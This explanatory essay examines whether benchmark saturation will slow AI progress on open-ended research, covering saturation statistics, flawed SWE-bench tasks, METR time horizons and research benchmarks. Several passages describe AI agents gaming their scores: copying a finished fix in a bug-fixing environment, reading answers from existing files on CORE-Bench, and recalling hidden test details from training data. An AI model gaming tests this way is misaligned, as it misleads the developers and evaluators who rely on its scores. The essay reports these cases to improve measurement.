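# Will benchmark saturation slow AI progress on open-ended research?

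## What benchmark saturation is and why it might slow research progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models, usually because they all score close to the maximum. Benchmarks now saturate quickly. The host of a podcast from the research group Epoch AI estimated that most new benchmarks stay useful for a few months, and very good ones for a year or two.

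Research is open-ended when it has no fixed method and no known best answer. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to take over AI research, and many forecasts of explosive progress assume that they will succeed. Saturation could stall that plan if models improve mainly by practicing on scored tasks and the useful scores are running out. If saturation only means that the tests have become too easy, the plan could go ahead without anyone being able to measure its progress well.

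### Three tasks compared

GPQA is a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, released in late 2023. The questions are written so that a web search will not turn up the answers and an expert in one field will struggle with questions from another. The question writers knew every answer in advance, so a program can mark the test in moments. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, dates GPQA's saturation to the winter of 2025, about two years after its release.

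The NanoGPT speedrun is a research task with a measurable target. Competitors train a small language model until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls to a set level, and the fastest run wins. Nobody knows the shortest possible time or which change to the training code will bring the next record, but a program can score each run from its loss and training time. *Progress over Points*, a paper that proposes a benchmark of this type, calls such problems "open-ended yet measurable" and reports a record of its own that beat the previous one by three seconds.

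Suppose someone asks why a certain training method works. There is no answer key and nothing to time. A researcher has to think up possible explanations, decide what evidence would settle the question, and recognize when to abandon a failed approach and start over. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents, meaning models that act over many steps with little supervision, cannot make these decisions by hill climbing. Hill climbing means making repeated small changes and keeping those that raise a measured score, so it doesn't work without a score. The researcher needs research judgment, which is the ability to choose questions, weigh evidence and drop bad directions without quick feedback.

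Kirgis and colleagues use "open-ended" as the opposite of "verifiable". A task is verifiable if a program can check its result quickly and cheaply. The speedrun is both open-ended and verifiable, which is a reason to treat the two properties as separate. Much of the disagreement about saturation is about how much of AI research resembles the speedrun and how much resembles asking why a method works.

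### When a test stops separating models

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the test's ceiling. The researchers infer that ceiling from the best results so far instead of assuming it is 100%.

A hypothetical example shows what "statistically alike" means. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the two best models score 95% and 96%. The standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ questions, roughly how much luck moves it, is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. This is about 1.5 points for the first model and 1.4 for the second, which gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for the difference between them. The gap is one point, but it would have to be around four before chance became an unlikely explanation. A later model can't pull far ahead either, because the current best is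 only four points below a perfect score.

This definition does not depend on human performance. If models all beat the experts but still differ measurably from one another, the test remains useful. Five models can also all score about 30%, with no reliable difference between them and most of the test unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation. It can come from a weakness the models share, or from a test too noisy to tell them apart.

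A capability index combines many benchmarks into one scale so that people can still compare models after some of the benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains that Epoch's index works because scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, even across subjects, though nobody is sure why.

A time horizon measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the evaluation organization METR calculates it. For most of its tasks, which come largely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, METR pays skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the task takes people. The model's 50% time horizon is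 the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

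### How a score trains a model

Developers use scores to train models as well as to compare them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that highly rewarded attempts become more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the firms that supply them with training tasks, give the example of fixing a bug in a software project. The model receives the code, the tools to edit and run it, and a set of failing tests. The reward depends on whether the tests pass afterwards. An environment is a task together with the tools, data and grader a model needs to practice it.

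The model learns from differences between its attempts at a task. If 2 attempts out of 64 succeed, training can favor what the model did in those two. If all 64 fail, or all 64 succeed, every attempt gets the same reward, so there is nothing to favor. Developers therefore look for tasks that a model succeeds at only some of the time. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, and a developer might discard a task once the rate reaches about 70%.

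The cheapest way to grade a model's work is with a program. When no program can judge the work, developers can have a person or another model grade it against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Burnham gives the example of APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in law, consulting and banking. One of its tasks might be to determine whether a data breach violated European privacy law, and an answer would lose a point for leaving out a particular contract clause. The cycle in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and improves is called the reward loop. The loop is closed when it runs without a person scoring each attempt. Training requires so many attempts that having a person score each one is slow and expensive.

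A closed loop has its own weakness, because the reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of using unit tests, small automatic checks that programmers write, as a proxy for working code. A model can exploit a proxy through reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In the bug-fixing environment, for example, it might find the finished repair in a later version of the project and copy it.

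The model is also only part of the system being tested. The software around it, called a scaffold, supplies tools, memory and instructions. Orchestration divides a job among several agents and combines their work. Improving either one can raise the score on a research task without changing the model.

### What saturation could mean for progress

Saturation might affect only measurement, with models still getting better at research but no test registering the improvement. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), by a member of METR's staff, describes something close to this happening in early 2026. Anthropic had used a set of tests to show that its earlier models fell short of a dangerous level of capability. Claude Opus 4.6 saturated those tests, so the company asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level colleague,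 and they said no. METR has a similar problem and now marks time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. None of this slows research, but it leaves outsiders, and to some extent the companies, worse informed about how fast research is going.

Saturation would be more serious if it deprived developers of the signal they use to train models and choose between them, because it would then cause slower progress. A team that tries a new training recipe needs to know whether the resulting model is better, and it can't tell if the old and new versions both score 96%. Training tasks can also become too easy, since a model learns nothing from a task it always solves. But developers buy and build many tasks that outsiders never see, so a saturated public leaderboard is weak evidence that a developer has run short of useful scores.

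Finally, scores may have stopped rising because ability has stopped rising. Research progress would then slow whether or not anyone ran a benchmark, and harder tests would not help, because models would score low on them and not improve. Uninformative benchmarks could also cause such a stall, since a developer that cannot tell its better models from its worse ones may eventually stop producing better ones.

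### The argument that no wall is near

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently came to believe that AI progress will continue, and fast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. A large part of his reason is that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. AI has shown little sign so far that it can ask deep questions of its own, but Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter.

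The general case against a slowdown rests on five claims. Evidence could count for or against each of them.

1. Saturation describes the test. A saturated benchmark has become too easy, and models that look alike on it will separate again on harder tasks. Burnham thinks that even a benchmark saturated on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of what models can do with a number. The strongest denial is that flat scores can equally come from models that have stalled, and that, as Akhtar and colleagues concede, the data needed to tell the two apart rarely exist.

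2. Scores on new research benchmarks climb quickly. If models were close to their limit in research, scores on recently built tests should creep upward or stay put. Some of these tests have plenty of room, since they ask for the fastest program or the best-trained model, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) sees no reason to call them saturated when a model reaches the human baseline. Kirgis and colleagues would answer that such benchmarks contain only research that someone has already reduced to a fixed metric, so that even a steep climb says little about the rest.

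3. Developers can produce training tasks as fast as their models use them up. A growing shortage of usable tasks would count against this, as would a rising share of faulty ones. The best reason for doubt comes from people in the business, who told Barber and Denain that keeping up quality while producing more is their main bottleneck.

4. Developers can close the reward loop on research. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that AI research has many measurable stand-ins for progress, such as a model's loss on text held back from training, or the speed at which it masters an unfamiliar video game. The sharpest reply is one that Patel quotes from a critic, Cindy Wu: somebody must first define a metric that models cannot game, and that is most of the work.

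5. Gains on scored tasks carry over to work that nobody can score. Epoch AI treats this as an open question, and it was the subject of a debate in 2025 about "benchmarks and gaps". Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described the opposite outcome in a discussion that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026): AI could become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment and still fall short in the world outside, though Millidge considers this unlikely.

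A forecast of continued progress does not need all five claims to be equally strong. Patel's forecast depends mostly on closing the reward loop. If AI systems can find better learning algorithms by optimizing for measurable targets, those algorithms may produce models with the missing abilities, even if today's models never acquire good judgment from scored practice. Someone who thinks a lack of that judgment is what holds AI research back will first want evidence that gains carry over to unscored work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, which two of Kirgis's co-authors write, takes roughly that position. It predicts that hill climbing will bring quick gains on narrow goals such as efficiency, but not broad self-improvement. Even if all five claims are true, research could slow for a reason unrelated to scores, such as a shortage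 of computing power.

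## How to tell whether a flat score reflects the test or the model

When scores on a benchmark stop rising, either the models have stopped getting better or the test no longer picks up the improvement. Five questions help to tell which. Are the top models really tied? Are the tasks they fail faulty or impossible? Does the scoring stop giving credit above some level of performance? Are there enough hard tasks? Have scores on other tests stopped rising too? This order makes sense because comparing a test with others is of little use before finding out whether its answer key is right.

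### How a steady gain can look like a slowdown

Percentage scores flatten near the top even when ability rises steadily. Statisticians often describe test scores with a logistic curve. If a model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the test by $x$, its expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose a developer releases five models. The first has an ability equal to the test's difficulty, and each later model is one unit more able than the one before.

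| Ability above the test's difficulty | Expected score | Gain over previous model | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points | 7.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points | 20 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points | 55 |

Every step in ability is the same size, but the score gains shrink from 23 points to 3, so someone watching the score might conclude that progress was stalling. On a 200-question test, the last gain could also be due to chance.

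It helps to count errors instead. The ratio of right to wrong answers grows by the same factor at every step, and the last model makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the one before it. This only works if the answers marked wrong are actually wrong. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%.

### Are the top models tied?

The saturation index that Akhtar and colleagues devised compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. If $s_1$ and $s_5$ are their scores and $n$ is the number of questions, the index $S$ is

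$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

$R$ is the gap divided by the expected noise. $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the models are clearly separated. Akhtar and colleagues call an $S$ of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high. On a 200-question test where the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best scores 92%, $R$ is about 0.45 and $S$ is 0.82. If the fifth-best model scored 70%, $S$ would be 0.02.

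Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of $n$ in their formula for the noise, rather than by $n$ as is usual, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Dividing by $n$ would change the 0.82 in the example to 0.06. When they repeated their analysis with the full $n$, benchmarks kept roughly the same order from most to least saturated, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five bands. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

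The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are, so stagnation, where models tie far below the ceiling, gets as high a value as saturation. Telling the two apart requires a separate judgment about where the ceiling is. In stagnation, unlike saturation, the models may really be stuck, but stagnation can end. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles on which models clustered well below the ceiling until a new kind of model scored much higher.

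They applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports on new models and from widely cited papers. The index was high or very high for 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated: 55% of those more than five years old were saturated, compared with 43% of those from the last two years, but a trend this weak could be chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because a larger $n$ shrinks the expected noise in the formula.

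Two common precautions, keeping test questions private and asking for open-ended answers, made no measurable difference to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found similar index values for private and public benchmarks, even though developers can't train on questions they have never seen. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Their comparison of answer formats is firmer. The 31 benchmarks that let the model write its own answer were about as saturated as the 28 with a fixed set of choices, and the two groups were of similar age. However, asking for open-ended answers is different from setting an open-ended research task, because a model that writes a program in its own way may still be solving a problem whose solution the examiner already has.

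A tie means that the test can't separate the models, but they may still differ in ability. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each require a model to fix a reported problem in a real software project. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that the top ten agents spanned 19.2 points in September 2024 and 3.6 points two years later. The test can reliably detect differences of about 6 points, so it can no longer separate the top ten. But they have not all run out of tasks to solve. Each of the top ten solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks in April 2026, whereas today's top ten solve 91% between them.

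### Are the failed tasks wrong or impossible?

Some tasks stay unsolved because nobody could solve them as written. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI compiled, was a standard measure of AI programming until the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was because of the models or the tasks.

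OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that the description leaves out.

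About 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. A model that solved all the others but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%, so the best score of 81% was already close to the practical ceiling.

A model could get past that ceiling if its training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Higher scores therefore partly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and flat scores partly reflected bad tests, so neither was strong evidence of whether models were getting better at programming.

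Grading can also be too lenient. Dong and colleagues corrected SWE-bench Verified scores using results from a stricter set of tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's previously passing solutions. Before the correction, 23 of the top 30 agents were statistically tied with the leader. Afterwards, only five agents remained in the leading group. Lenient grading had therefore caused some of the apparent convergence at the top, although the correction did not separate any agent from the next one in the ranking.

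Scores can stay near the maximum even after a test is repaired. CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data behind a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce particular results. After scores had neared 100%, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, examined records of agents' attempts. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as reading an answer from an existing file instead of running the code. These faults would have been hard to find earlier, because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into the errors or use the shortcuts. The researchers corrected or removed the bad tasks and added ten new ones, which left 39. The best agent then solved all 39, and the next four each solved 38. The high scores therefore mostly reflected the agents' ability to do what the test asked, rather than faults in the test.

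The same experiments show that the scaffold, the software around a model, can easily make a capable model look weak. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the corrected tasks with one scaffold and 95% with another. Claude Opus 4.6 got its perfect score with the scaffold on which GPT-5.4 did badly. Evaluators should therefore try a model with different scaffolds before attributing a flat score to the model.

### Does the scoring stop at a cap?

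A benchmark that marks each task as passed or failed gives the same credit to an answer that barely passes and to one that is ten times better. Dong and colleagues re-scored published runs from eight agent benchmarks to see how much this hides. Their clearest example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants try to find the best solution to an optimization problem. Its official score, which has no cap at human level, separates the top ten models into three groups. When the researchers instead passed any run that matched the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and all ten models tied. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant, but pass/fail marking doesn't record by how much.

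The usual response to a saturated test is to make it harder. Raising the bar to the level of the contest winner separated the newer models into two groups, but 89% of the older models then scored zero on every task. A single bar can distinguish models only if their results fall on opposite sides of it, so raising it moves the useful range without widening it. This makes it hard to track progress over several years.

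Dong and colleagues propose graded credit. Let $J$ be the result that a run achieves, $J_{\text{base}}$ a weak baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ the result of a human or expert solution. A valid run receives

$$\min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

Suppose a program initially takes 100 seconds and an expert cuts that to 25, a fourfold speedup. A model that also reaches 25 seconds scores 1. A model that reaches 12.5 seconds, an eightfold speedup, scores $\log 8/\log 4 = 1.5$. The limit of 3, here a 64-fold speedup, stops one unusual task from dominating the average. With this score, the three groups reappear on ALE-Bench.

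The researchers also re-ran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work by typing commands into a computer. The tests for these tasks already measured a quantity such as running time, but reported only whether it met a threshold. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes and failures. On one task all their runs passed, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. The differences on individual tasks are large, but three attempts per task provide only weak evidence for an overall ranking.

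Graded credit helps only when many runs have passed the cap and there is some quantity to grade. On METR's tasks, fewer than 4% of runs beat the reference, so there was little extra to measure. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail marking already separated the best models well, and graded credit blurred the differences. Dong and colleagues sampled 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found none where the scoring discarded a quantity that could be graded. Work that people or models grade against a rubric, including much research, often has no such quantity either.

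When models all answer a test's questions correctly, evaluators can still compare how they reached their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on questions that the three best models from an earlier six-month period had all answered correctly. The researchers kept only newer models' correct answers and had another model compare, in pairs, the full records of how the newer models reached them. They used these comparisons to predict how well the newer models would do on harder questions, with less than a fifth of the error of a baseline that used the saturated scores alone. However, the method underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, when the judges and comparison models predated them. It may therefore fail when a new kind of model makes an unusually large advance.

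Pass/fail scores also leave out cost and usefulness. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.4's 97% on the corrected CORE-Bench at about 60% lower cost. In their small randomized study, five evaluators reproduced results from 20 papers and took about twice as long without an agent as with one. The evaluators were all co-authors of the study, and the papers' published results gave them a target, so the study is weak evidence about more open-ended work. Still, agents that had saturated a test of a research task also saved people a lot of time on that kind of task.

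### Are there enough hard tasks?

A test needs tasks that the best models fail. For example, METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Estimating it requires tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and METR is running out of tasks that are long enough for the strongest models.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of these 31 and estimated the length of the rest. The added tasks reduced the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5. Its estimated horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 12 hours, and the upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times. But the interval was wide again for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February. The newsletter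 Understanding AI reported that it ran from 5 to 66 hours.

With so few failures on long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on how METR analyzes the data. In a note that March, METR (2026) tried several alternatives for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was then 12 hours. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved, the estimate fell to 9 hours. A better record lowered the estimate because a few careless failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope gently, so that it crosses 50% at a much longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to about 7 hours, almost entirely because this removed a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well.

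With this kind of saturation, the estimates can keep rising but become too uncertain to show whether ability has jumped or its growth has slowed. Adding more tasks of the same length would not solve the problem, since no task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours. METR has since turned to longer and more open-ended tasks.

### Do other tests agree?

If models tie on one test but separate on others, the first test is probably the cause. If scores level off on several tests that have sound answer keys, no cap and plenty of unsolved tasks, the models are the more likely cause. These tests need to differ in format, because a weakness in one format may affect every test that uses it. Nadgir and colleagues tried a modest version of this check with 19 new tasks, mostly from fields that CORE-Bench had not covered, such as physics and engineering. The top five agents again tied near the maximum,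 which suggests they had not merely adapted to the original set.

A capability index extends the comparison to many tests at once. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the Epoch Capabilities Index is built. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$, the slope, controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch estimates all of these numbers together from published and internal scores. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

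Models that have taken both an old test and a new one make it possible to put scores from the two tests on the same scale. For example, if both tests have a slope of 1, and model A scores 50% on the old test while model B scores 88%, the logistic curve places B two units above A. On the new test, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%, which places C two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, although A and C have never taken the same test. C would be expected to score 98% on the old test, where it would be hard to distinguish from other strong models. Scores near 0% or 100% carry little information about capability, so Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

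Two tests with different slopes can give opposite impressions of the same progress. Epoch estimates that ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, are equally difficult. But a model needs to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. If models improved steadily, ARC-AGI scores would rise quickly and then flatten while WeirdML scores were still climbing slowly.

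### Why an index does not settle whether progress is speeding up

Epoch AI treats its index as a linear scale, on which a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere. It therefore takes a steeper trend as a sign of faster progress. But Epoch also notes that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. When the index was launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that held, a steady gain of ten points a year would take a one-hour horizon to 4 hours after one year and 16 hours after two. The same progress would look constant on a chart of the index but accelerating on a chart of hours.

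The benchmark scores can't show which chart is right. Suppose someone replaces capability with $h = 2^{C/5}$, which doubles with every five index points, and difficulty with $d = 2^{D/5}$. The index formula then becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+(d/h)^{k}}$$

with $k = 5\alpha_b/\ln 2$. Every predicted score stays exactly the same, so both scales fit the data equally well. METR's curve has this second form, with $h$ as the time horizon and $d$ as the length of the task. An index can show that one model is ahead of another, and that models are still improving after an old test has flattened. But whether the improvement is steady or accelerating depends on which units one chooses.

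A sudden bend in the trend is harder to dismiss, because a smooth change of units won't put a corner in a straight line, though a change in the tests might. If benchmark designers start testing the skills that developers are currently working on, new models can appear to leap ahead partly because the tests now favor their strengths. When METR updated its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time for leading models' time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the new set shared most of its tasks with the old one.

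Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adds that its method for detecting acceleration looks for a single date when progress speeds up, but a real acceleration might be gradual. Developers can also train for the benchmarks in an index, which would raise a model's index score more than its general ability. These cautions apply to companies' private indices too, including the one Anthropic uses to track its own models.

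## How fast scores on open-ended research benchmarks rise

Scores on research benchmarks have risen fast where agents get an exact score after every experiment and can make progress by combining known techniques. In one 2026 experiment, GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between a standard training program and the human record, and the newer Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. Scores are much lower where agents must invent a method that works in several settings or decide for themselves how to measure progress. Most of these harder tests have results from only one generation of models, so it is too early to say how fast their scores are rising.

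People who expect rapid progress often cite progress in programming. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) that AI has already automated a major component of AI research, and cites Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on SWE-Bench. But an agent fixing a reported bug knows that a fix exists, while an agent on a research benchmark has to improve a method that already works and may not know whether a better one exists. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's review of public models in November 2026, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

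### The first comparisons with human experts

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues), which METR released in late 2024, describes seven environments. Their tasks include speeding up a piece of code for graphics chips and repairing a language model's damaged embeddings. Each participant gets a weak starting solution, a machine with one to six H100s (Nvidia chips widely used to train AI) and a way to check the score. The comparison with people is unusually thorough, with 61 experts making 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the designers' own strong solution in 24%.

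The agents, built on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best compared with human experts when time was short. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The experts' 32-hour score was the best of four separate attempts. Agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most of these solutions achieved little, but a few were excellent, and both models wrote chip code that beat that of all nine experts who tried the task.

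These results cover only models from 2024, so they give a starting point for measuring progress but not a rate. Companies have since reported results on tests of this kind as thresholds. In a note on the cost of AI research, METR (2026) cites the reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as examples, which record only whether a model reaches the score that people achieve in a set time.

Other early results were less encouraging. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) tested agents on seven machine-learning competitions that call for new methods, and the best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) asked agents to reproduce past records in the NanoGPT speedrun. Models such as o3-mini fell short of the human speedups even when given a detailed explanation of the changes to make.

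### Average runs and best runs

The reported rate of progress depends heavily on whether researchers count an agent's average run or its best one. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) report both in *ResearchGym*. They took five machine-learning papers from 2025 conferences, removed each paper's new method, and kept the data, the scoring program and the older methods used as baselines. The agent had to beat those baselines with its own method. It had one GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model use, and it could run the scoring program at any time.

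GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times. In the table, 1.00 is the result published in the original paper. The last column shows the best baseline the agent received at the start, calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Average of three runs | Best of three runs | Baseline supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Processing text about materials | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
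| Matching images with text | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning from replayed experience | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

On the materials task, one run scored 0.49 and the other two produced no valid result. Counting the failures as zero gives an average of 0.17. The best-of-three score shows what the agent can sometimes do, while the average is what a user can expect from a single attempt.

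The last column changes the picture more. A best score of 0.94 on the first task sounds close to success, but the agent started with a method that scores 0.99. A better measure is the share of the gap closed. If $b$ is the baseline's score, $h$ the human result and $x$ the agent's result, this share is

$$g = \frac{x-b}{h-b}$$

On the first task, baseline accuracy is 86.8%, the published result is 88.0%, and the agent's best run reached 80.4%. The share is about −5 because the agent finished below the baseline by about five times the gap between the baseline and the published result.

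Only one run in 15 beat the baseline. It was on the time-series task, where the score combines two measures. The agent beat the published result by 27% on one measure but fell 13% short on the other, where it also did worse than the baseline. This was still a success on a task whose original paper had earned a distinction at a leading conference, but one run is little evidence of how often the agent would repeat it.

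More attempts raise the best score even if the model stays the same. If each run has a probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 1 in 15, this is 19% for three runs and 50% for ten. Someone who compared an old model's best of three runs with a new model's best of ten could therefore see a large improvement even if the new model were no better.

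ResearchGym also reports that the newer GPT-5.2, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, averaged 0.62, well above GPT-5's average of 0.39 but below GPT-5's best-of-three score of 0.76. Neither comparison is fair, because GPT-5.2 had a different scaffold and limits of 24 hours and $20. Claude Opus 4.5, in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, averaged 0.24 because it produced a valid result on only two of the five tasks.

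To measure fairly how fast scores rise, researchers should run the old and new models on the same tasks with the same scaffold, budget and number of attempts, then divide the gain in $g$ by the time between the models' release dates. They should do this for both the average run and the best run. They also need more than three runs per task. GPT-5's scores on the first task varied so much that the standard error of its average is about 0.2, as large as many of the improvements researchers would want to detect.

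Bespoke Labs follows part of this recipe in its benchmark AutoResearchExam. Every model works for 24 hours in the same scaffold. It sees a validation score after each submission but never its score on a hidden test. If the validation score rises and the hidden score doesn't, the model has fitted its solution to the validation test rather than found a better method.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the closest thing to a long record of people and agents researching the same problem. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. AI agents share credit for four of the records.

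Researchers have built several benchmarks from the speedrun, and they differ in where the agent starts. In *Progress over Points*, OpenAI's o3 started from the leading program as of August 2025 and set the record by cutting the training time by 1.4%. But this was the best of about 900 attempts.

In May 2026, coding agents did much worse on a benchmark called NanoGPT-Bench. Codex, Claude Code and a system called Autoresearch recovered only 9.3% of the progress that people had made, according to the newsletter Loop Daily (2026). (MLRC-Bench's figure is the same by coincidence.) The agents spent most of their computing time adjusting hyperparameters, settings such as the speed at which a model learns. They rarely tried new algorithms, and Claude Code and Autoresearch tended to discuss algorithmic ideas without implementing them.

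People have also made much of their progress with simple changes. METR attributes a 21-fold speedup, out of the total 31-fold, to contributions it classes as shallow or moderate, such as changing a setting or adopting a new software library. But later records depended more on new ideas. A third of the records set after January 2025 involved an idea invented for the speedrun, compared with one of the first 20. An agent that only adjusts settings will therefore do worse the later it joins.

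Newer models have done much better on a related test. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models in the summer of 2026. The agents tried to reduce the number of training steps a small language model needs to reach a target loss, mainly by improving the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the model at each step. They started from a tuned program that needs 3,290 steps, and the best claimed human result was 2,600. Each agent had eight H200s, the successor to the H100, and no internet access. A result counted only if it held on average over eight training runs, by a margin that chance alone would exceed about once in a thousand tries.

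The runs varied in length, so the headline results are hard to compare. The table gives the share of the gap each model's best run had closed after 24 hours and by the end of the run.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Days to best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Intellect's scaffold) | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
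| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
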